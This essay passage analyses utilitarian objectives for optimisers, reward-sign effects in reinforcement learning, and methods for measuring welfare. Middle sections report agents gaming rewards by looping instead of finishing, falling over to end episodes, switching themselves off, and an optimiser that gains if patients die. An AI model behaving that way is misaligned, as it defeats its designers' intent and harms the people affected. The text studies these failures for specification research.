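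People who study the same lives can disagree about whether those lives have positive or negative welfare. Knutsson (2017) reports how the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated the lives of US farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens similar ratings, −8 and −7 respectively, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and Shields gave them a −8. Someone maximising total welfare, and counting only the chickens, should open more meat-chicken farms if Norwood is right and close them all if Shields is. Knutsson calls these ratings judgement calls. Chickens, unlike people, can't be surveyed about where their neutral point lies.

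### Smart's argument from world destruction

If only suffering counts, zero is the best possible score, and a world with nobody in it achieves it. This is the basis of Smart's 1958 objection to Popper, which has become the standard argument against negative utilitarianism. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made a similar argument in 1955, against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to make up for. The argument goes roughly like this:

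1. Someone has a way to kill everyone painlessly.
2. If people go on living, at least one of them will suffer.
3. So killing everyone minimises suffering, and a negative utilitarian must do it.
4. But it would be wrong.

The second premise holds even if there is very little suffering. In one version of the argument, the only trouble left in a paradise is mild and brief, and the conclusion still follows.

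Knutsson distinguishes this from the complaint that negative utilitarians give happiness too little weight. Smart's argument concerns killing, and it gets much of its force from making the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. Knutsson's reply is that similar arguments apply to rival theories, including the one that Smart's followers usually prefer. Consider three possible futures:

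| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Score if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes on living | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 | −500 |
| Someone kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone kills everyone and creates a larger population | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 |

Both the negative and the classical utilitarian would kill everyone, but the classical utilitarian would then replace them. If everyone killed had to be replaced, only the classical utilitarian would kill anyone. Classical utilitarians must also end the world without replacing it whenever future suffering would exceed future happiness. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a version of the replacement argument in 1984. Knutsson observes that academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's argument.

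A classical utilitarian might answer that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. He also thinks that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. People accept putting down an injured animal, or a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder, but few would accept killing someone to make room for a happier replacement. He seems right about replacement. But the other examples give the negative utilitarian less support. The injured animal is spared its own agony and the murderer is a threat, whereas the victims in Smart's thought experiment include billions of people who want to live and threaten nobody.

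Both sides can also say that killing everyone would be a bad idea in practice. If humans disappeared, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, or sentient life might evolve again, with nobody around to help. But humans who spread through space might take suffering with them. A classical utilitarian who tries to replace humanity risks destroying a good future and putting nothing in its place. Both sides also have strong reasons to cooperate with people who want to go on living. Knutsson finds these considerations too mixed to favour either theory. Adopting a firm personal rule against killing doesn't help either, since killing everyone would still be right under the theory whenever it really did produce the best result.

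Knutsson's comparison succeeds against anyone who gives up negative for classical utilitarianism because of Smart's argument alone. It doesn't make either theory a safe objective for an optimiser, and the two may differ in practice. Knutsson doubts that killing everyone without replacement is the easier option on a global scale, partly because an AI capable of it might go on to create vast numbers of sentient beings. On a farm or in a hospital, however, ending lives is nearly always easier than creating better ones. An optimiser with limited power is therefore more likely to find the negative utilitarian solution of killing without replacement.

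Knutsson denies that there is any positive welfare. When he examines his own experience, even after major accomplishments, he finds relief but nothing he would place above neutral. On this view, an empty world only ties for best with a world whose inhabitants have no troubles. That makes the ideal more attractive, but it doesn't answer Smart's objection, because any real future will contain some trouble and so be worse than an empty world.

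### Enormous populations just above zero

Maximising total happiness has the opposite problem. A life barely above zero still adds to the total, so enough such lives can outweigh anything. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people have wonderful lives at +100, for a total of 100,000. Any population of more than 10 million people at +0.01 has a higher total, although each life is barely worth living.

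The very repugnant conclusion adds people with terrible lives to the larger population. If it adds 1,000 people at −100, that population needs just over 20 million people at +0.01 to have the higher total. A life at +0.01 could be dull throughout, or it could contain decades of agony and just enough bliss to outweigh them, because a lifetime total doesn't distinguish between the two.

One repair is to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some higher level, such as +1. Each life at +0.01 then counts as −0.99, so no number of them can outweigh the 1,000 wonderful lives. But lives at +0.5 now count as −0.5 each, even though they are good for the people who live them. Adding 203 such people scores −101.5, while adding one tortured person at −100 scores −101, so the rule ranks adding the tortured person as better.

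Views on which no life is better than neutral, often called minimalist views, avoid both repugnant conclusions. If happiness can't take anyone above zero, no number of happy people can make up for one who is tortured. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued in 2018 that every plausible view still implies something just as repugnant, a claim related to the impossibility theorems of population ethics. A minimalist view that adds up suffering does have such an implication. Suppose 20,000 people are in slight pain, and creating one person at −100 would reduce each person's pain by 0.01. This would remove 200 units of suffering and add 100, so on this view we should create that person.

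Defenders of minimalist views reply that this is less repugnant, because the terrible life at least relieves other people's suffering. Classical utilitarians must accept the same trade and a worse one, in which the 20,000 people are already at +100 and the terrible life raises each of them to +100.01. The reply has some force, but it compares the views only on the terrible lives they would create, leaving out the wonderful lives that minimalists see no reason to create. Minimalists consider this fair, because nobody exists to miss out.

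That is more plausible for people who have never existed than for people who are already alive. Minimalists answer much as Vinding answered Ord, by imagining that no world exists yet and asking whether we would create one. If we wouldn't create a nearly perfect world knowing that one of its inhabitants will suffer, our reluctance to end such a world may only be attachment to what already exists. However, this test works only if ending a life is equivalent to never starting one. The two are equivalent if only future experiences matter, but someone who agrees with Smart can reasonably say that killing a person takes something from her, while failing to create her takes nothing from anyone.

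### How much extinction costs

Economists who put a value on human survival also need a zero point. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. They assume that welfare drops to zero at death, which forces them to keep the welfare of the living from going negative. Otherwise, extinction could count as an improvement. In one of their main cases, the welfare of someone who consumes c times the neutral level is

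welfare = 2 × (1 − 1/√c)

This is zero when c is 1 and never reaches 2, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner discount future welfare by 3 per cent a year and suppose that AI raises annual growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent. The planner should then accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. (Their text puts this at 0.0028 per cent, but their table and their formula both give a probability of 0.0028.)

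Growiec and Prettner's results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the neutral level. If it were only 10 times that level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 20 per cent. Moving the neutral level has the same effect on the comparison as adding a constant to everyone's welfare. It changes how much people lose by dying, but doesn't affect choices between futures in which everyone survives. When the value of present lives is close to zero, people lose little by dying and could gain a great deal from growth. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that people should invest much more in AI safety therefore depends partly on how good they assume ordinary life is.

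### When death scores zero by default

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the agent runs forever, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. But if the agent can stop, a plan that stops early collects the constant fewer times, so adding it can change which plan is best.

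In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study death for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. The probabilities this agent assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1, for example 0.9. They interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. They prove that this is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of entering a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward forever. The designer doesn't have to specify this zero, because it results from adding up only the rewards the agent receives.

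Suppose the agent knows how its world works and one of its actions means certain death, which has a value of exactly zero. If rewards are never negative and at least one other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero, so the agent chooses death. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal. A designer can prevent this by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward by the same constant.

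An agent that has to learn about its world behaves differently, because it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that it was never in danger. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path the agent actually takes, its estimate of the chance of dying tends towards zero even if the danger is real.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has to mean death, since it could just as naturally mean that the agent doesn't know what happens next. One cautious response is to assume the worst possible continuation. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but the risky action has a one-half chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards count for a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and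 so on. The table shows the value of repeating each action forever, before and after subtracting 3 from every reward.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Rewards | Always safe | Always risky | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 | Risky |

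The constant reverses the choice if the missing probability represents death, but makes no difference if it represents ignorance, because the worst continuation also gets worse by 3. So the link between the sign of the rewards and the agent's attitude to death depends on the interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death, but they admit that interpreting it as ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst. When an operator can switch the agent off and its rewards then stop, death is the better interpretation of that part of the risk.

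### Agents that loop and agents that quit

The same effect occurs in real programs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Under both, the agent gets zero once the task has ended.

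Their example has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. Moving from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. Moving from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D is 0 for that step. With base-10 logarithms, the positive formula gives rewards of 0.301, 0.477 and 0. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the two paths are worth

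expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77

one loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The agent earns more reward by looping, although it is meant to imitate an expert who doesn't loop. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for moving from start to middle were below about 0.01. If the rewards stayed fixed, an agent that looped forever and never reached the goal would collect about 15. In practice the discriminator would keep adjusting the rewards, but it could never penalise looping, because this formula has no negative rewards.

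Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias. They show that even if the discriminator recognises the expert's actions perfectly, an agent with positive rewards can get more reward by looping than by finishing when the discount factor (the weight of each step relative to the one before) is above about 0.62. Most designers set it close to 1.

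The negative formula causes what Jena and colleagues call termination bias. Every step gives a negative reward, so the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. This is fine if the only way to end the episode is to finish the task. But a simulated hopping robot's episode ends when it falls into a bad pose, so its quickest way to stop losing reward is to fall over.

The sign of the reward can produce some of the desired behaviour by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the hopping robot an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the robot earned the same positive reward at every step whatever it did. Without seeing any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's performance, because staying up longer earned more reward. The same positive reward formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600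 human demonstrations.

They fix this by adding an end state, with a marker that identifies it, to every demonstration and every attempt. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other, so the reward is no longer fixed at zero, and the agent receives it at every step after finishing. In the three-state example, the expert reaches the end two steps earlier, so an end reward above about 0.15 per step makes the expert's path better. If the discriminator couldn't tell the expert's end state from the agent's, D would be 1/2 and the end reward would be 0.301, well above that threshold. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

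The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. At 0.301 per step, the end state in the example is worth about 30, while the expert's two steps together earn 0.77. An agent could therefore do almost as well by reaching the end in the wrong way. Jena and colleagues found that agents with the learned end reward settled on inferior behaviour in small grid worlds, including one where opening any door ended the episode but only the red door completed the task, and another where touching lava ended it. They instead recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents trained with this formula often learn to end the episode early, because the discriminator easily recognises their clumsy first attempts and so most early rewards are negative.

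### The agent's reward and other people's welfare

In both ethics and reinforcement learning, a total covers only the time that someone or something is there to be scored, so its sign determines whether more of that time is better. But an agent's reward is not its welfare, and a negative reward doesn't mean that the agent suffers. The reward isn't other people's welfare either, even when a designer calculates it from their welfare.

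Imagine an agent that runs a hospital ward and receives an hourly reward equal to minus the patients' total pain. If its rewards stop when it is switched off, it does best by switching itself off, even though this does not reduce the patients' pain. A different system, an optimiser, predicts the patients' pain for years ahead and minimises it, including any pain that occurs after the optimiser is switched off. It gains nothing by switching itself off, but it does gain if no patients are alive. Martin and colleagues' theorems apply to the agent, and Smart's argument applies to the optimiser. Assigning a suitable reward to the agent's shutdown would not protect the patients.

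The patients' deaths need their own score. This is technically easier to provide, because the optimiser is still running when a patient dies and a designer can subtract any amount for the death, but choosing the amount is harder. Kostrikov and colleagues could learn the value of an ending from an expert who knew when the task was finished, whereas nobody can demonstrate how many people there should be or how long they should live.

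## Defining and measuring suffering and happiness

The hospital ward example treated the patients' total pain as a known quantity for the optimiser to minimise. Calculating that total requires deciding what to count and then finding a way to measure it. The definition has to come first, because a good measure of one kind of suffering can miss another kind entirely.

### What the words can mean

So far, suffering has meant experience that feels bad. There are two other common definitions. On one, people suffer when something they strongly want doesn't happen. On the other, only a state that the sufferer finds unbearable counts, which is roughly where Vinding would put his threshold. Any two of the three definitions disagree about some case:

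| Case | Unpleasant experience? | Frustrated desire? | Unbearable state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runner's legs burn, and she wants them to, because it means she is training hard | Yes | No | No |
| A father wants above all for his daughter to be safe, and doesn't know that she died this morning | No | Yes | No |
| A clerk has a dull headache and wishes it would go away | Yes | Yes | No |

The runner suffers only if suffering is defined as unpleasant experience, and the father only if it is defined as frustrated desire. The clerk's headache is unpleasant, but he can easily bear it.

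If we ask a father how he feels, and he doesn't know that one of his desires has been frustrated, he will tell us he is fine. Anyone who counts frustrated desires as suffering therefore has to check whether people's desires have been met, as well as ask them. Most measures of human welfare rely on asking people, so they capture a frustrated desire only if the person knows about it.

Happiness can mean pleasant experience or satisfaction with one's life. A nurse in a refugee camp may be tired and worried for most of every day but rate her life 9 out of 10 because she thinks it is the right way to live. She is unhappy by the first definition and happy by the second. An heir who enjoys his days but thinks he is wasting his life is the reverse. An optimiser that maximised pleasant experience might move the nurse to a beach resort, even though she would have good reason to object.

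### Measuring moments

Experience sampling involves prompting people on their phones at random times to report how they feel at that moment. This avoids errors in how people remember their week, but it is bad at catching experiences that are rare and brief. Suppose someone has one ten-minute attack of agony a week, and her phone prompts her six times a day during her 16 waking hours. A prompt will coincide with an attack about once every 16 weeks, and she may not be in a state to answer it.

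A cheaper method is to have people divide yesterday into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and rate several feelings for each. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a statistic for such data, the U-index, which is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling the person reports is a negative one. The U-index can be used directly as a negative objective. It depends only on which of a person's own feelings was strongest, so her 4 for sadness doesn't have to mean the same as anyone else's.

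However, the U-index does not measure intensity. Someone who is slightly bored for two of her 16 waking hours has a U-index of 12.5 per cent. Someone who spends one hour in agony from a kidney stone and enjoys the rest of the day has a U-index of about 6 per cent, and so appears to have had the better day. An optimiser minimising the U-index on a limited budget would treat the boredom first.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

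Data on life satisfaction are much easier to collect. Interviewers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury's wellbeing guidance, which supplements its Green Book on appraising public spending, uses a unit based on these answers called the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on the scale for one person for one year. If a programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, it produces 200 WELLBYs.

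For a programme that saves lives, each extra year again counts as its score minus the zero point, which researchers call the neutral point. Dupret and Plant (2026) write in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that analysts often also count the grief that relatives are spared and discount later years.

The WELLBY measures life satisfaction and omits how people feel day to day, so a refugee camp nurse who rates her life 9 out of 10 scores 9 however exhausted she is. It also leaves out everyone who can't answer a life satisfaction question, such as babies, people with advanced dementia and animals. Its moral assumption is that raising someone from 1 to 2 counts exactly as much as raising someone from 8 to 9, so a government that wanted to prioritise relieving misery would have to add its own weighting.

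### Health as a gain or as a loss

Health economists have both a positive and a negative measure. The positive one, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), multiplies years of life by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for death. To find the weight of an illness, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. A state that people judge to be worse than death gets a negative weight.

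The negative measure is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). It counts the years people lose by dying early, plus the years they live with an illness multiplied by a severity weight that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a woman lives for ten years with an illness of severity 0.3 and dies from it 20 years early, she has 7 QALYs over that decade, and the illness causes 3 + 20 = 23 DALYs.

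The two measures are roughly opposite but differ in several ways. Counting DALYs requires choosing a reference lifespan, so that the years lost to a death can be calculated. The usual severity scale treats nothing as worse than death, so a year of unrelieved agony counts as at most one DALY. Minimising DALYs does have one advantage over minimising total suffering. Killing a patient adds lost years to the total, so the objective does not create the incentive to kill that Smart objected to. A program could still keep the total down by preventing births, since someone who never exists has no years to lose.

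Both measures stop at full health, so they score a blissful year and an ordinary healthy year the same.

### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint method treats the intensity and duration of pain separately. Researchers developed it for farm animals, but the arithmetic isn't specific to them. The method has four grades of pain. Roughly, the sufferer can ignore annoying pain much of the time, hurtful pain interferes with what she is doing, disabling pain crowds out nearly everything else, and excruciating pain is intolerable even for a short time.

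For each stage of an injury, the researchers estimate how long it lasts and how likely the pain is to be of each grade. If a stage lasts ten hours, and they think the pain is 70 per cent likely to be disabling and 30 per cent likely to be hurtful, it contributes 7 disabling hours and 3 hurtful hours. If one individual in five has the injury, the population average is 1.4 disabling hours and 0.6 hurtful hours. Experts judge these probabilities from signs such as behaviour and tissue damage. The totals measure only pain and do not include pleasure.

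The result is four numbers, one for each grade. An optimiser that needs a single number also needs weights, and the choice of weights can change which outcome ranks as worse. Suppose one treatment leaves a patient with 200 hours of annoying pain and another leaves her with one hour of excruciating pain. If an annoying hour counts as 1, the 200 hours are four times as bad when the excruciating hour counts as 50, but the excruciating hour is two and a half times as bad when it counts as 500. The two treatments are equally bad at a weight of 200. Measuring the hours of pain does not determine which weight is right.

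In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Vinding (2022) questions whether there has to be such a weight, as he does in his reply to Ord. He notes that a pain someone rates at 100 is not made up of 100 mild pains, so we can't assume that enough mild pains add up to it. He cites the philosopher Justin Klocksiem's absolute threshold between "discomfort" and "genuine pain", and suggests that there could be another before unbearable suffering. As a toy model, he imagines that discomfort is activity in one brain circuit and genuine pain is activity in another, so that moving from discomfort to pain would be a small step into a new dimension. He prefers a fuzzy threshold, on which it might be true only to a degree of 0.01 that one state is lexically worse than a slightly milder one.

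Vinding is right that ranking pains from 1 to 100 doesn't license adding them up. This is a reason to doubt any particular weight, but it doesn't show that no weight exists. People do trade pains of different grades when they choose between a brief, nasty operation and a long ache, and those choices are at least some evidence of how to weight them. Around the excruciating grade, where there are no such choices to go on, a specifier can report the four numbers separately or show the decision under several weights. Both are better than picking a weight such as 50 or 500 and hiding it in the code.

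### Where people put the neutral point

One way to find the neutral point is to ask people. In a pilot study reported in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people in the UK, recruited online, where they would put themselves on a life satisfaction scale if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied. The mean answer was 5.30, and 69.5 per cent chose exactly 5.

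They also asked 79 of these people at what level their lives would stop being worth living, ignoring any effects on others. The mean answer was 1.26, with nearly half answering 0 and another fifth answering 1. So respondents in the same ten-minute survey put "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" about four points above "no longer worth living", on average.

Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, including these two. They vary enormously with the question:

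| What respondents had to judge | Sample | Mean, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder that is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The level at which life stops being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
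| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither average is very reliable. The two estimates from samples of 1,800 make up 88 per cent of the weighted average, and they use a scale that mixes several definitions of wellbeing. More importantly, the respondents were answering different questions. Some were asked when they would rather be dead, and others when they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so an average of their answers doesn't clearly measure either point.

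Five of the eight estimates come from unpublished surveys. One of these is the figure of 2 cited in the Green Book, which comes from a survey of 75 people and a paper that, according to Dupret and Plant, is not available anywhere. The choice of neutral point can greatly change the monetary value of a WELLBY. Suppose the government values a year in full health at £60,000 and healthy people rate their lives at 8. If the neutral point is 2, a healthy year is 6 WELLBYs, worth £10,000 each. If it is 5, a healthy year is 3 WELLBYs, worth £20,000 each.

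One possible explanation for the gap between 5.30 and 1.26 is that people care about something besides satisfaction. If they expect to enjoy much of their lives even while dissatisfied with them, they can sensibly want to go on living at 2 out of 10. Dupret and Plant suggest that 2 may be the level of satisfaction at which people expect to be neither happy nor unhappy. If so, someone who thinks welfare is pleasant experience should use a happiness scale and put the neutral point at its middle, while someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction has more reason to let each person decide where it lies.

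The low answers may also be partly an artefact. Samuelsson and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought it wrong to call a life not worth living, or imagined a bad period rather than a whole life at that level. They had already simplified the survey because a trial group of 24 gave nonsensical answers to the harder questions. Nearly half of the respondents also picked the lowest number on the scale, so we can't tell how many would have gone lower.

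These surveys measure what people believe about their own lives, which matters, but they can't fix the neutral point without a decision about what welfare is. Dupret and Plant advise showing how the result changes with different neutral points. That seems right, and a range from 0 to 5 would be more honest than the single value 2.82.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Adding up answers also requires that different people use the scale in the same way. If Peter and Anna are equally well off, but he rates his life a 7 and she rates hers a 5, an optimiser that gives priority to low scores will help Anna first. Such differences mostly cancel out in large groups if they are random, but not if they vary with nationality or age.

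Samuelsson and colleagues asked respondents what a 10 meant to them. About 34 per cent said it was the most satisfied any human could be, while 42 per cent said it was the most satisfied they personally could become. Only 70 per cent used the same kind of standard for 0 as for 10. A reader commenting on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* raised a deeper difficulty. He would take most of his worst days after therapy over most of his best days before it, so he had not known earlier how high the scale went.

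Comparisons between countries give the most worrying evidence. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) uses the Global Flourishing Study, in which interviewers in 22 countries asked the same people to rate their satisfaction with life and their position on the Cantril ladder. The ladder runs from the worst to the best possible life for them. Although the interviewers told people to keep the ladder in mind when rating their satisfaction, the two country rankings had a correlation of only 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order. Egypt ranked near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder.

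Different wording can't fully explain why survey results differ. The World Values Survey and the Gallup World Poll ask almost the same question about satisfaction, but African countries scored on average 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey. Some of the gap may come from the surveys' timing, though *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* finds that such differences persist over time. It also finds that research on what makes lives go better within a population appears more robust than country rankings. So a world body that sent aid to whichever country reported the lowest average would be relying on the rankings, which appear to be the less robust evidence.

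To partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales, researchers describe a fictional person, ask everyone to rate that person's life, and use the differences to adjust people's ratings of their own lives. Such studies generally find that people's answers are not perfectly comparable, but that the bias is rarely large enough to make a benefit look like a harm. The correction still relies on the same kind of doubtful assumption, because everyone must picture the fictional life in the same way.

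### Bond and Lang's objection

Suppose everyone uses the scale in the same way. There is still no guarantee that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Two people in group X both score 5, while in group Y one person scores 3 and the other scores 8:

| | Scores | Mean score | Mean of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 1.609 |
| Group Y | 3 and 8 | 5.5 | 1.589 |

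Group Y is happier on average if we use the raw scores, but group X is happier if we first take their natural logarithms. Taking logarithms keeps everyone in the same order but makes a step near the bottom of the scale larger than a step near the top. If the answers only show the order of people's happiness, they give us no reason to prefer one column over the other.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects nearly all research on happiness. Surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Economists usually assume that these answers reflect a continuous level of happiness, that this level follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, and that people choose an answer according to their level. They then estimate each group's mean.

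Now suppose that group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Group A is happier on average. But we could equally well replace each person's happiness *x* with *e* to the power *x*, which leaves everyone's order and everyone's answer unchanged. The mean becomes

e^(mean + variance ÷ 2)

which is about 4.5 for A and 6.9 for B. Group B is now happier, because its members are more spread out and the new scale stretches the top. A scale that stretched the bottom would favour A. Only if the two variances are exactly equal is the ranking safe from a change of this kind, and in real data they almost never are.

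Bond and Lang discuss two examples that matter to policy. Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. The Easterlin paradox is the claim that countries don't get happier as they get richer, although richer people are happier than poorer ones. Whether the experiment made people happier, and whether the paradox exists, depends on whether happiness has a normal or a log-normal distribution. Bond and Lang also tested nine well-known areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed for a reliable ranking.

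Some comparisons hold on every scale that preserves order. If group Y had scored 5 and 8, it would rank above X on all such scales, because at least as many members of Y as of X would be above any given level. Comparisons of medians also hold, since changing the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But the median is a poor objective for anyone worried about suffering, because if fewer than half of the people are in agony, it doesn't change when their agony gets worse.

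A logarithm makes losses at the bottom of the scale count for more, which a negative utilitarian may want anyway. But estimating how people feel when they choose a 3 is different from deciding how much that feeling matters. If an objective function applies a logarithm because the bottom of the scale is compressed and then a weight because suffering matters more, its specification should state both reasons, since nobody can separate their effects by looking at the total.

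### Do people use the scale evenly?

Bond and Lang show that some stretching of the scale would reverse most findings. Most of the replies address whether people actually use the scale that way, which Bond and Lang don't show. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a review of the evidence on how people answer such questions, concludes that any deviations are too small to change many practical conclusions.

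One kind of evidence about self-reports is what people do after they answer. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the UK and Australia over several decades, with about 700,000 observations. They compared each person's satisfaction with a job, home, partner or health in one year with whether that person had quit, moved, separated or gone to hospital by the next. People who gave lower numbers were more likely to leave. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted these actions better than a set of variables such as income, marital status and education.

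Most of the margins between the satisfaction number and the other variables were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the satisfaction number explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the other variables explained 8.9 per cent. Still, these are impressive results for a number that people come up with in a few seconds. The answers also predict divorce, which would be hard to explain if they were just noise.

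The graphs were also close to straight lines, so a one-point drop raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount over most of the scale. This shows that each point reflects an equal change in feeling only if the link from feelings to actions is also straight, and nobody has measured that link. If the link is curved, an opposite curve in how people turn feelings into numbers could cancel it and still produce a straight line. And because Kaiser and Oswald mostly compare people with their own earlier selves, their results don't show whether Peter's 7 reflects the same level of feeling as Anna's 7.

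Another approach is to ask people directly how they use the scale. In the pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues, 56 per cent said they treated the steps as equal. The pilot also asked what height, income and number of friends would count as a 0, a 5 and a 10. For height, the average answers were about 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, which are almost evenly spaced. For income, they were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half. A few very large answers inflate that last average, but the result still suggests that people who space the steps evenly for height may not do so for other quantities.

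The largest study is by Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. In April 2026 they had 1,127 people in the UK and the US rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then drag markers for each number along a line, so that the distances matched what they had meant. The markers started in random places, to avoid suggesting an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise how uneven a scale is with

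C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.174 after excluding people who failed the checks and correcting for lack of effort. About 36 per cent of people said they had wanted perfectly equal gaps, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave values from 0.12 to 0.17. Leaving the markers in their random positions would give about 0.3, so people clearly did better than chance, although some of the unevenness may come from clumsy dragging.

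By this formula, taking logarithms on a scale from 1 to 10 has a C of about 0.25, somewhat above the average range of 0.15 to 0.20. But a much milder transformation can flip the ranking of X and Y. The two groups tie once each step between 3 and 5 is worth one and a half times as much as each step between 5 and 8, and the mildest transformation that achieves this has a C of only about 0.05.

Group Y's lead was fragile because it was small and the groups had very different spreads. To see how common this is, Kaiser and Lepinteur reran 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers, covering 28,522 estimates of how something relates to wellbeing. If any order-preserving scale is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign, turning a benefit into a harm. With a C in the average range, about 25 per cent can. Among the main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent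 level, almost none can change sign within that range. Estimates from natural experiments and policy reforms were also harder to reverse. Measures of trust and attitudes to risk, which few economists want to abandon, have the same problem. In the top five economics journals, 58 per cent of estimates for trust and 56 per cent for attitudes to risk could change sign under some scale, compared with 41 per cent for wellbeing.

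This answers Bond and Lang well on whether unemployment is bad for people, but much less well on how bad it is. Using data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed, assuming equal gaps. With a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be between $186,000 and $312,000. Across several studies, the average ratio between the effects of unemployment and (log) income ranged from 2 to 5.

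An optimiser needs these ratios, whereas a minister who only wants to know whether a job scheme helps can rely on the sign. A program that divides a fixed budget between job schemes and cash payments needs a figure for how many pounds one job is worth, and a plausible change in how people use a scale could move much of the budget from one to the other. *A Happy Probability* is therefore too optimistic about at least one kind of practical conclusion. Bond draws a lesson from his work that fits the newer evidence. He told Paul (2019), a writer for Purdue University, "People like a single summary score; it's a really seductive thing," but added that it usually isn't the best policy.

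### Is suffering harder to measure than happiness?

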